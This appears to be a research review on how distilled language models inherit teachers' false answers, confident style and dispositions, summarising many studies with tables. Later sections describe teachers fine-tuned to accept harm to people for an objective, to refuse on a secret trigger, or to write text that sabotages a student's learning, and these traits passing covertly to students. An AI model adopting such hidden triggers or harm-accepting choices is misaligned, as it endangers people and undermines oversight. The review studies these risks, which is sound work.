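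On some multiple-choice questions, almost every model chooses the same wrong option. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark that all 37 models got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same one of the nine wrong options, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

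Models also often agree on false answers when there are no options to choose from. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines code that refers to nonexistent software modules. Fifty-five percent of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25 percent of the other hallucinated items. The study suggests gaps in the pretraining data as a likely cause.

Models can even agree on claims they can't have copied, because the claims are about concepts that appear in no training text. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model writes a multiple-choice question about a concept it has made up, and another answers it in a separate session. The 13 models picked the intended answer 54 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The models may invent things in similar ways, or the wording of the questions may have given the answers away.

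If no second student is available, other models can provide a baseline. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models answer each question in ten benchmarks five times. For each pair of models, they took the pairs of responses with at least one wrong answer and calculated the share *O* in which both gave the same wrong answer. They estimated the expected share *X* from the two models' error rates and from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same question matched. The corrected score is

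$$\kappa = \frac{O - X}{1 - X}.$$

Suppose two models are each wrong half the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in a third of the cases where at least one is. If the other models' wrong answers match 60 percent of the time, *X* is 0.20. An observed share of 0.28 then gives a κ of 0.10.

The average κ was 0.167 for the pairs of models whose open-ended writing was most alike and 0.086 for the pairs whose writing was least alike. Tieman and Markou measured this similarity by how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by the models' texts. A student that learns to write like its teacher might therefore also share more of the teacher's errors, although they did not test distillation. Two models can have a positive κ without one having copied the other, because the expected share assumes that their errors are independent, while most models fail on the hard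 questions.

Some studies compare only which questions two models get wrong, which is not enough to detect copying. *HalluScore* (2026), for example, reports a 65.8 percent overlap in the questions on which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 hallucinate, but the two models may have given different false answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers a more informative measure, which compares the probabilities two models give to each answer option and adjusts for their accuracy.

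### Planted errors

The most direct evidence comes from teachers trained to make specific mistakes. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of eight items to score. They fine-tuned some teachers to stop after the seventh item about 20 percent of the time, and others to repeat an item's ID. The students almost never made these errors before distillation.

They compared three ways of learning from the teacher. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text, as in DeepSeek's distillation. The other two, reverse KL and forward KL, were forms of on-policy distillation. Reverse KL, the loss described earlier, scores the student's own tokens by the teacher's probabilities. Forward KL trains the student towards a token sampled from the teacher at each point in the student's text. The last three columns show the rise in the student's error rate in percentage points.

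| Student and teacher | Planted error | Teacher's error rate | Teacher's text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | Short list | 19.4% | 19.8 | 13.4 | Under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B | Short list | 21.8% | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Olmo-3.1-32B | Short list | 20.8% | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | Repeated ID | 20.1% | 18.5 | 19.9 | 0 |
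| Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B | Repeated ID | 18.8% | 21.3 | 14.3 | 0 |

Students that trained on the teacher's text learned to make the error about as often as the teacher did. Reverse KL passed on almost none of it within 42 training steps. The reason is that reverse KL changes a token's score in proportion to how likely the student already is to write it. If the student makes an error with probability *p* and the teacher with probability *q*, the log-odds of the student's error move at a rate proportional to

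$$p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

under reverse KL, and to *q* − *p* under forward KL. With *q* at 20 percent and *p* at 0.07 percent, the push towards the error is about 50 times weaker under reverse KL. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that the formula predicts which method passes on the error but not how fast.

Reverse KL only delays some errors. With five times as many steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs learned to cut the list short. When a Qwen3 student already made the error in at least 0.11 percent of its responses, it reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps. The on-policy phase of Qwen3-14B's training could therefore have strengthened false claims that the student already made occasionally, even if it rarely introduced new ones.

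These planted errors are habits that show up in about a fifth of the teacher's responses, whereas a false claim about an obscure person might appear in the training text once or never. Another test is closer to a false fact, because the teacher sometimes wrote a particular made-up ID, ten tokens long. Students trained with forward KL learned to invent an ID instead of writing a real one, but they didn't learn the teacher's made-up ID. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text might have had a different result, because the students would have seen the whole made-up ID.

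When Qwen3 students always chose their most likely token, their outputs looked almost perfect, but when sampling they made the teacher's error at its full rate. A test for copied claims should therefore sample several answers to each question.

### Memorised text in translation

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether students copy naturally occurring errors. They trained large translation models on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs for each of five language directions. They then trained smaller student models on the large models' translations of the same sentences, and baseline models of the students' size on the original translations.

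They counted exact matches with the original translations and cases of *extractive memorisation*, in which a model produces the full original translation after seeing at most 75 percent of the source sentence. They also counted *natural* hallucinations, in which the model gives the same translation for at least five source sentences, and *oscillatory* hallucinations, in which a translation repeats the same pair of words at least ten times. The increases in the table are relative to the baseline, not percentage points.

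| Measure | Student compared with baseline | Student compared with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 3.4% more | Fewer |
| Extractive memorisation | 57% more | Less |
| Natural hallucinations | 13.8% more | Fewer |
| Oscillatory hallucinations | 31% more | More |

The students memorised more of the original translations than the baselines did, although they saw only the 18 percent that their teachers had reproduced exactly. They also memorised the teachers' own wording, which made up 59 percent of their extractive memorisation. One source sentence about the electrical industry in the Dominican Republic ended with the name of a website. When the sentence stopped at "Dominican", a student still added the website's name, which it had learned from its teacher's output, although nothing in the source supported it. The teacher did not add the name.

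The students' higher rate of natural hallucinations could also come from the teachers, which had even more of them. Copying is less likely to explain the oscillatory hallucinations, since the teachers produced fewer of them than the students or the baselines did. Similarly, looping in small reasoning models was more common in students than in their teachers.

Dankers and Raunak briefly fine-tuned teacher models on text that the models already translated confidently and well, then trained new students on the teachers' output. Oscillatory hallucinations fell by 59 percent in the students. Fine-tuning the teachers on random text instead gave no reduction.

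The students also rarely reproduced translations that their teacher had low confidence in. If the same is true of reasoning models, false claims that a teacher makes consistently are more likely to pass to a student than guesses that change each time. But these were small models trained from scratch to translate, and the researchers measured memorisation on sentences from the training set. The questions in SimpleQA may have no counterpart in a reasoning model's distillation data.

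Learning from a teacher can also reduce hallucination. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on ordinary instruction data, with or without a larger teacher's probabilities for each token. Adding the teacher raised the consistency of Llama-2-7B's summaries with BBC articles from 73.8 to 76.2 percent. Gains for other models were similar or smaller, and some measures fell. The test measures faithfulness to a supplied text, so it doesn't show whether the student copied false claims from its teacher.

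### Knowledge passed on through unrelated text

A student might also acquire a teacher's false beliefs from text that never states them. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested a similar possibility with benchmark knowledge in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They fine-tuned teachers on questions from GPQA or ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice science benchmarks, then had them write either number sequences or answers to general questions from the Dolly dataset. Students learned from this material by either imitating the text or matching the teacher's probabilities, which makes four channels in total.

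For one student, Qwen3-0.6B, they repeated the process with a "clean" teacher that had not trained on the benchmark. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent. Before distillation, the student scored 26.3 on GPQA and 50.0 on ARC-Challenge.

| Channel | GPQA, clean teacher | GPQA, trained teacher | ARC, clean teacher | ARC, trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, text | 28.3 | 29.8 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
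| Numbers, probabilities | 28.3 | 29.3 | 52.0 | 55.5 |
| Dolly, text | 26.3 | 31.3 | 49.2 | 57.3 |
| Dolly, probabilities | 25.8 | 29.8 | 49.0 | 56.7 |

The GPQA result is more relevant because the teacher had trained on the test questions, so a gain could mean that particular answers reached the student. But the test has only 198 questions, so the largest difference between the trained and clean teachers, 5 points, is ten questions, or about one standard error. Averaged over four students from the Qwen and Gemma families, GPQA accuracy rose by 3.2 points after training on number sequences and 4.8 points after training on Dolly text, but three of the four students had no clean-teacher comparison.

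The ARC-Challenge result is much stronger. With Dolly text, the trained teacher's student scored 8 points higher than the clean teacher's student, a difference of about four standard errors. However, the trained teacher had learned from different questions than those in the test, so its student gained a general ability to answer such questions, not particular answers. The Gemma students hardly improved on ARC-Challenge, though the larger one was already near 90 percent. Most of the results come from a single training run, so another run could give different results.

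Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger. The teachers refused almost every time, but students trained to imitate their text refused only 1.7 percent of requests with the trigger, no more than before distillation. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities picked up much more of the behaviour, and one refused as many as 85.5 percent of these requests.

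A false claim about one obscure person is probably more like the trigger than like a general skill, because it appears only when a question mentions that person. If the teacher's text never mentions the person, a student that imitates the text has little to learn the claim from. DeepSeek trained its students to imitate text, not to match the teacher's probabilities.

### Students that claim to be another model

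When another company's model claims to be ChatGPT, the false claim seems easy to trace to a teacher, since the model may have learned it from ChatGPT's responses. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used adversarial prompts to draw out such claims. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another known model in 25 percent of attempts and R1 in 29 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao almost never produced suspicious answers.

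These claims can arise without distillation. Lee and colleagues found them far more often in base models than in the chat models made from those base models. The rate was 21 percent for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 percent for the chat version. They take this as a sign that base models are more distilled, but web pages that quote ChatGPT would have the same effect. Later fine-tuning can teach the model its proper name.

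In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 more recent models in up to 120 adversarial conversations each. The share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from zero to 82 percent. It fell between versions, from 61 percent in Kimi K2.5 to 11 percent in Kimi K2.6, and from 74 percent in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 percent in Qwen3.6-Plus. Better training on the model's own identity could explain these falls without any change in distillation, and Krishna and Jain call their evidence correlational.

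Models also misidentify themselves when distillation is an unlikely cause. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), leading questions could get OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify themselves as Claude. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found such confusion in 7 of 27 models and attributed this to hallucination, because the confused models' outputs were unlike those of the models they named. This difference makes it unlikely that the confused models were relabelled copies, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a student can learn from its teacher's text and still differ from it.

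Even proof that a student learned to say "I am ChatGPT" from its teacher would reveal little about whether students copy factual errors. The statement is true when ChatGPT writes it and becomes false only when the student repeats it. It can also appear many times in a teacher's responses, unlike a mistake about an obscure award.

### How many SimpleQA errors could be copies

A student can't have copied a wrong answer from a teacher that always answers the question correctly, so comparing their accuracy gives a rough upper limit on copying. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, R1 answered 29.7 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 7.3 percent correctly. On at least 22 percent of all the questions, therefore, R1 was right and the student was not. Since the student declined very few questions, at least about a fifth of its wrong answers were to questions that R1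 got right. The checkpoint that generated most of the student's training traces was almost as accurate as R1.

In chemistry, one student made an even larger share of its errors on problems its teacher solved. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compares two students with their teacher, Kimi K3, on 5,000 reactions. The 8-billion-parameter student failed on 2,860, and the teacher solved 52 percent of those. The 27-billion-parameter student solved two-thirds of the reactions the teacher failed on. Some of these differences may come from self-training.

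*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes students that reached a correct intermediate answer, rechecked it and switched to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same point, it stayed correct 89 to 95 percent of the time. The students had introduced these errors themselves, though the paper attributes other errors to overconfidence learned from the teacher.

For the SimpleQA questions that R1 also gets wrong, the main argument against copying is that the training text is mostly mathematics and code. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave roughly 3,900 wrong answers on SimpleQA. If copying explained half of them, its training text would have to contain the same false statements about nearly 2,000 of the test's obscure facts. DeepSeek's filter for correct answers makes this even less likely, although it checked only the final answers.

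Searching the training text for the people, places and dates in SimpleQA would give a firmer estimate. Copying could be more common in subjects such as medicine, where a teacher's reasoning contains many facts that a student may later need.

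## Whether students copy a confident manner of answering

If few of a student's false answers are copied from its teacher, the student must produce most of them itself. It may still have learned the teacher's confident manner of answering. On this account, distillation trains the student to write fluent explanations, checks and a firm conclusion even when it lacks the relevant facts. This could happen alongside the mismatch in knowledge that Schulman described, but it doesn't require the training text to contain any facts that the student lacks.

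### Imitators of ChatGPT

The idea that students copy a confident manner of answering is older than reasoning models. In early 2023, many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's output, and some reported results nearly as good as ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested such claims by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two of Meta's LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the imitation models' responses as at least as good as ChatGPT's. The models did less well on more specific tests.

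| | Before imitation | After imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Natural Questions accuracy, 7B | 17% | 10% | 31% |
| Natural Questions accuracy, 13B | 20% | 15% | 31% |

A model trained to imitate ChatGPT was asked how one family of learning algorithms improves on another. It wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the imitation model's explanation was wrong throughout.

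The answer format may explain part of the fall in accuracy. The researchers scored Natural Questions by exact match, which rejects a correct answer inside a full sentence, and they acknowledge a tension between conversational training data and benchmarks of this kind. Imitation doesn't always harm factual answers, since other copies of the LLaMA models improved to 22 and 27 percent after imitating about 6,000 short factual answers from ChatGPT. The experiment also had no second teacher with a more hesitant manner, so the authoritative tone might have come from fine-tuning on any polished text.

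### Checks that the model could not carry out

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, found a similar split between manner and accuracy in a reasoning model. They fine-tuned Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 10,750 long solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions came from OpenAI's o1, and about half were translations into Chinese. The table gives the results as percentages before and after this training.

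| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10.58 | 10.41 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 47.08 | 45.76 |
| ChineseFactEval, general questions | 69.08 | 62.65 |
| ChineseFactEval, misleading prompts | 89.70 | 92.65 |
| Experts' ratings, Auto-J queries | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Experts' ratings, LIMA queries | 77.2 | 87.2 |

The evidence for a loss of factual accuracy rests mainly on the general questions in ChineseFactEval. On SimpleQA the difference is about seven questions, which could easily be due to chance. The factuality scores measure accuracy, not hallucination rates.

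On some factual questions, the model wrote as if it were using a search engine, although it had no access to one, and made up the results. Huang, Zou and colleagues say this is the main reason that longer reasoning did not improve factuality, but they illustrate it with an example and do not count how often it happened.

A likely explanation is that a model can check a mathematical solution in writing, by substituting it back into the equation, but can't check an obscure date that way. A student that has learned always to check must then either skip the check for the date or invent its result.

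The same habit can prevent errors when the model knows the relevant fact. The misleading prompts in ChineseFactEval contain wrong answers, and the model became slightly better at rejecting those answers. For example, when a prompt called the Pearl River China's second-longest river, the model corrected it to the Yellow River.

On 100 general queries, mostly about planning, three experts also preferred the new model's answers. Those answers may have been better, but like the crowd workers in 2023, the experts rated the imitator more highly even though its factual accuracy had not improved.

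### Training on wrong and scrambled traces

If students learn form more than content, false statements in the training traces should do little damage, while scrambling the order of the reasoning steps should do a lot. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in mathematics in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on either 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B, or altered sets of traces. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

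| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70 percent of the digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Training on traces that ended in a wrong answer worked almost as well as training on correct ones. The average score across four benchmarks was 3.2 points lower, mostly because the student solved three fewer of the 30 AIME problems. The average on the other three benchmarks fell by only one point. Many steps in these traces were probably sound, but traces with random digits also helped, even though they contained false arithmetic such as "1+1=3". The student could already add, and it kept using its own arithmetic within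 the structure it had learned. The traces with random digits helped only when some of their digits were still correct.

Students trained on shuffled steps still imitated the style of reasoning, but their reasoning lost coherence. More than 92 percent of their responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The students also referred back to calculations they had never made. This is a more extreme version of the empty self-correction in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces.

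Adjusting fewer than 5 percent of the model's parameters was enough for it to learn the form. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within about a point of the original score or rose, so a student can learn a new way of reasoning without losing much of what it knew. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) similarly found that students trained on synthetic traces that copied the style of reasoning did comparably well, even when some of the traces led to wrong answers.

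These results suggest why the same kind of learning could help in mathematics but mislead on facts. In mathematics, the student can replace the teacher's false content with its own correct content. If it is asked about an obscure award and doesn't know the answer, it would present an invented one in the form it learned. This last step is an inference, because none of these experiments tested factual recall.

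### False traces with true answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, used tests closer to factual questions, although the tests supplied the facts in a passage. Each training trace first named the type of question and then quoted the fact needed to answer it. In the false version, both steps were wrong but the final answer was still right. The table gives the accuracy of the students' final answers, in percent.

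| Student | Test | No traces | True traces | False traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | CoTemp QA | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CoTemp QA | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CoTemp QA | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

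False traces led to better answers than true ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse answers in four. A trace doesn't have to be true to lead to a good answer, but the results don't show that its truth is irrelevant.

The falsehoods did affect what the students wrote in their own traces. On CoTemp QA, which asks about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B quoted the right fact 79 percent of the time after training on true traces and 57 percent after training on false ones. On bAbI, students trained on false traces never quoted the right fact. In one case, a Llama student cited a man's job at a Royal Air Force college and then correctly answered that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia. Students can thus learn to consistently make false statements, and this may not show in their final answers. DeepSeek's filter would not have removed such traces.

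Models trained from scratch show the same gap between traces and answers. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and Palod (2025) trained some models on traces unrelated to the accompanying problems. These models did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on problems unlike those in training. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which uses school mathematics, 0.5 percent of correct answers had invalid traces on problems with 15 operations, compared with 31.6 percent on problems with 23.

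That study also found that models copy an unnecessary feature of their training text. When all the training traces included quantities the problem didn't need, only 40 percent of the model's own traces left them out, compared with 99.9 percent after standard training. Even a small model trained from scratch can therefore pick up padding that has no effect on whether the answer is right.

### Hesitant traces and firm answers

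Distilled models copy a manner that is sometimes tentative. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a distilled model's wording on AIME problems with that of DAPO-32B, an RL-only model. The distilled model often used words such as "wait" and "maybe", while DAPO-32B almost never did.

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B almost never declined a question and was badly overconfident, which suggests that using words of doubt does not make a distilled student more cautious. Its training data may explain why. In DeepSeek's filtered traces, doubt is always followed by a correct answer, so a student that imitates them can learn to express doubt and then answer anyway, without learning that doubt is sometimes a reason to decline.

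The length of a student's reasoning is also a poor guide to its uncertainty. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares the number of tokens models use on a problem with the time people take to solve it. The correlation was 0.64 for the teachers. According to the study's abstract, which covers 14 models, students copied the length of their teachers' reasoning but not this relationship. A long trace from a distilled model may therefore reflect a learned habit more than the difficulty of the question.

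### Dispositions passed on through correct answers

A teacher might also pass on a willingness to guess through text in which it never guesses. *Imprinting* gives the strongest reason to take this seriously, although it tests a different disposition. Tang and Yen began by training two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. In one scenario, keeping a system online would delay a safety patch. One teacher learned to take the system offline first, and the other to keep it running. The resulting "harm-avoiding" and "harm-accepting" teachers remained about equally good at science questions.

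The teachers and an unaltered copy then answered science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained three students on each teacher's correct answers. The training text contained no harmful requests and no refusals. They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between achieving its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each student avoided the harm.

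| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The choice between the two altered teachers made a difference of 27.7, 15.2 and 23.5 points. When Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen and Granite students with other random seeds, the differences ranged from 16.7 to 27.7 points. The effect was weaker when both teachers were versions of a Mistral model, at 13.6 points for the Qwen student, 6.0 for Ministral and almost nothing for Granite.

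Much of the signal lay in about 2 percent of the tokens, at points where the two teachers would have chosen different words. These were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the difference from 27.7 to 19.6 points for the Qwen student and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the effect. A filter that checks only whether answers are correct would therefore let such a disposition through.

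Students also acquired the disposition through on-policy distillation, although the difference was smaller, at 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite. On-policy distillation therefore may not prevent a teacher's habits from spreading to its students.

*Imprinting* did not test hallucination or abstention on factual questions. In its two tests of whether students comply with harmful requests, the choice of teacher made no consistent difference. But the altered teachers did not differ clearly from the original on those tests either, so the students had little difference to pick up. A teacher's readiness to guess might pass to students as the attitude to harm did, or this might depend on the students seeing examples of guessing.

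### Overconfidence attributed to the teacher's RL

In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues argue more directly that RL teaches the teacher model to guess, and that distillation passes this overconfidence on to the student. If this were right, a distillation-only model could acquire the side effects of RL without being trained by RL itself.

Their first experiment shows that teachers can be poor judges of a student's reasoning. They had small Qwen and Gemma models write 16 responses to each question and scored each response *s* by

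$$\log p_{\text{student}}(s) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(s).$$

On-policy distillation favours responses with a low score. In 22 to 39 percent of the mathematics questions, a response with a wrong answer scored lower than one with a right answer. On three sets of knowledge questions, the share was 28 to 66 percent. On the hardest of these sets, it rose from 60 percent with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher to 66 percent with the 32-billion-parameter one.

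Zhan, Jing and colleagues describe this as the teacher preferring wrong traces, but the score also depends on the student. A wrong response can score low because the student rarely generates it, even if the teacher assigns it no higher probability than a right one. The finding also matters less for DeepSeek's students than for models trained by on-policy distillation, such as Qwen3-14B.

The claim about inherited overconfidence comes from a separate analysis of students that failed after learning from teachers deliberately altered to distil badly. The researchers used RL to reward each teacher for writing text to which a smaller model would assign low probability, while keeping its answers correct. While solving a simple problem about eggs, an altered Qwen3-8B generated text about adding numbers that "don't affect the final answer but confuse the model". The altered teacher scored 68 percent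 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but fine-tuning on its text lowered its student's score from 30 to 12 percent. Fine-tuning the same student on an unaltered teacher's text raised its score to 45 percent, so the failures provide little evidence about ordinary distillation.

Even for these students, the evidence of overconfidence is weak. Zhan, Jing and colleagues point to questions for which at least one of a student's 16 attempts was right but the most common answer was wrong. This pattern shows that the student's answers vary, which fits uncertainty at least as well as overconfidence. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the two measures (any attempt right and most common answer right) narrowed from 42 points before distillation to 30 after it. The researchers present the link to RL as a hypothesis and did not test it by comparing teachers that differed only in whether they had been trained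 with RL.

### The teacher's habits or the missing abstentions

The sharp drop in abstention after distillation could occur because the student copies its teacher's tendency to answer, or because its training text contains no examples of declining. Results from DeepSeek's students can't distinguish between these explanations, because R1 itself rarely declined and the reasoning traces contained no abstentions.

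Other experiments give more support to the explanation that students lack examples of declining to answer. In tests by Wei, Yang and colleagues, SFT eliminated abstention without any teacher model, so a model can stop abstaining without copying a teacher's disposition. Their Qwen model declined more often when they added traces that ended in "I don't know". Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT became less toxic as they were trained on more of its responses, and attributed this to the models learning when ChatGPT declines. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, students that imitated text containing no refusals did not pick up the teacher's refusals.

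*Imprinting* is the main reason not to dismiss the teacher's role, because it found that a disposition passed from teacher to student without any visible example. Researchers could use its design to test the teacher's role directly by training two versions of one teacher to have the same factual knowledge but different attitudes to uncertainty. A cautious version would decline to answer when unsure, and a bold version would always answer. Both would write reasoning traces for the same factual questions.

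Four copies of one chat model would then each learn from a different set of traces. Two sets, one from each teacher, would contain only correct answers to questions that both teachers had answered correctly. The other two would also include abstentions on the same additional questions. The cautious teacher would supply its own abstentions, but the researchers would have to write them into the bold teacher's traces. The first two sets would include extra answered questions so that all four sets were the same size.

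The table shows what each explanation predicts if the chat model declines to answer 40 percent of questions before training. The percentages are invented, and each column assumes that only one cause operates.

| Training text | Declined, if the teacher's disposition matters | Declined, if the examples matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious teacher, with abstentions | 40% | 40% |
| Cautious teacher, correct answers only | 40% | 2% |
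| Bold teacher, with abstentions | 2% | 40% |
| Bold teacher, correct answers only | 2% | 2% |

The second and third rows would distinguish between the explanations. If both causes contributed, those students would fall between 2 and 40 percent. The researchers would also need to count wrong answers, because a student could decline more often by refusing questions it would have answered correctly. A fifth copy could learn from abstentions on the questions the student itself usually gets wrong. This would test whether the teacher's abstentions fall on the wrong questions for the student because the teacher knows more.

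Each condition would need several training runs. In *Imprinting*, changing only the random seed sometimes moved a student's harm avoidance by 4 to 9 points, so in a single run, ordinary variation could look like a small effect of the teacher.
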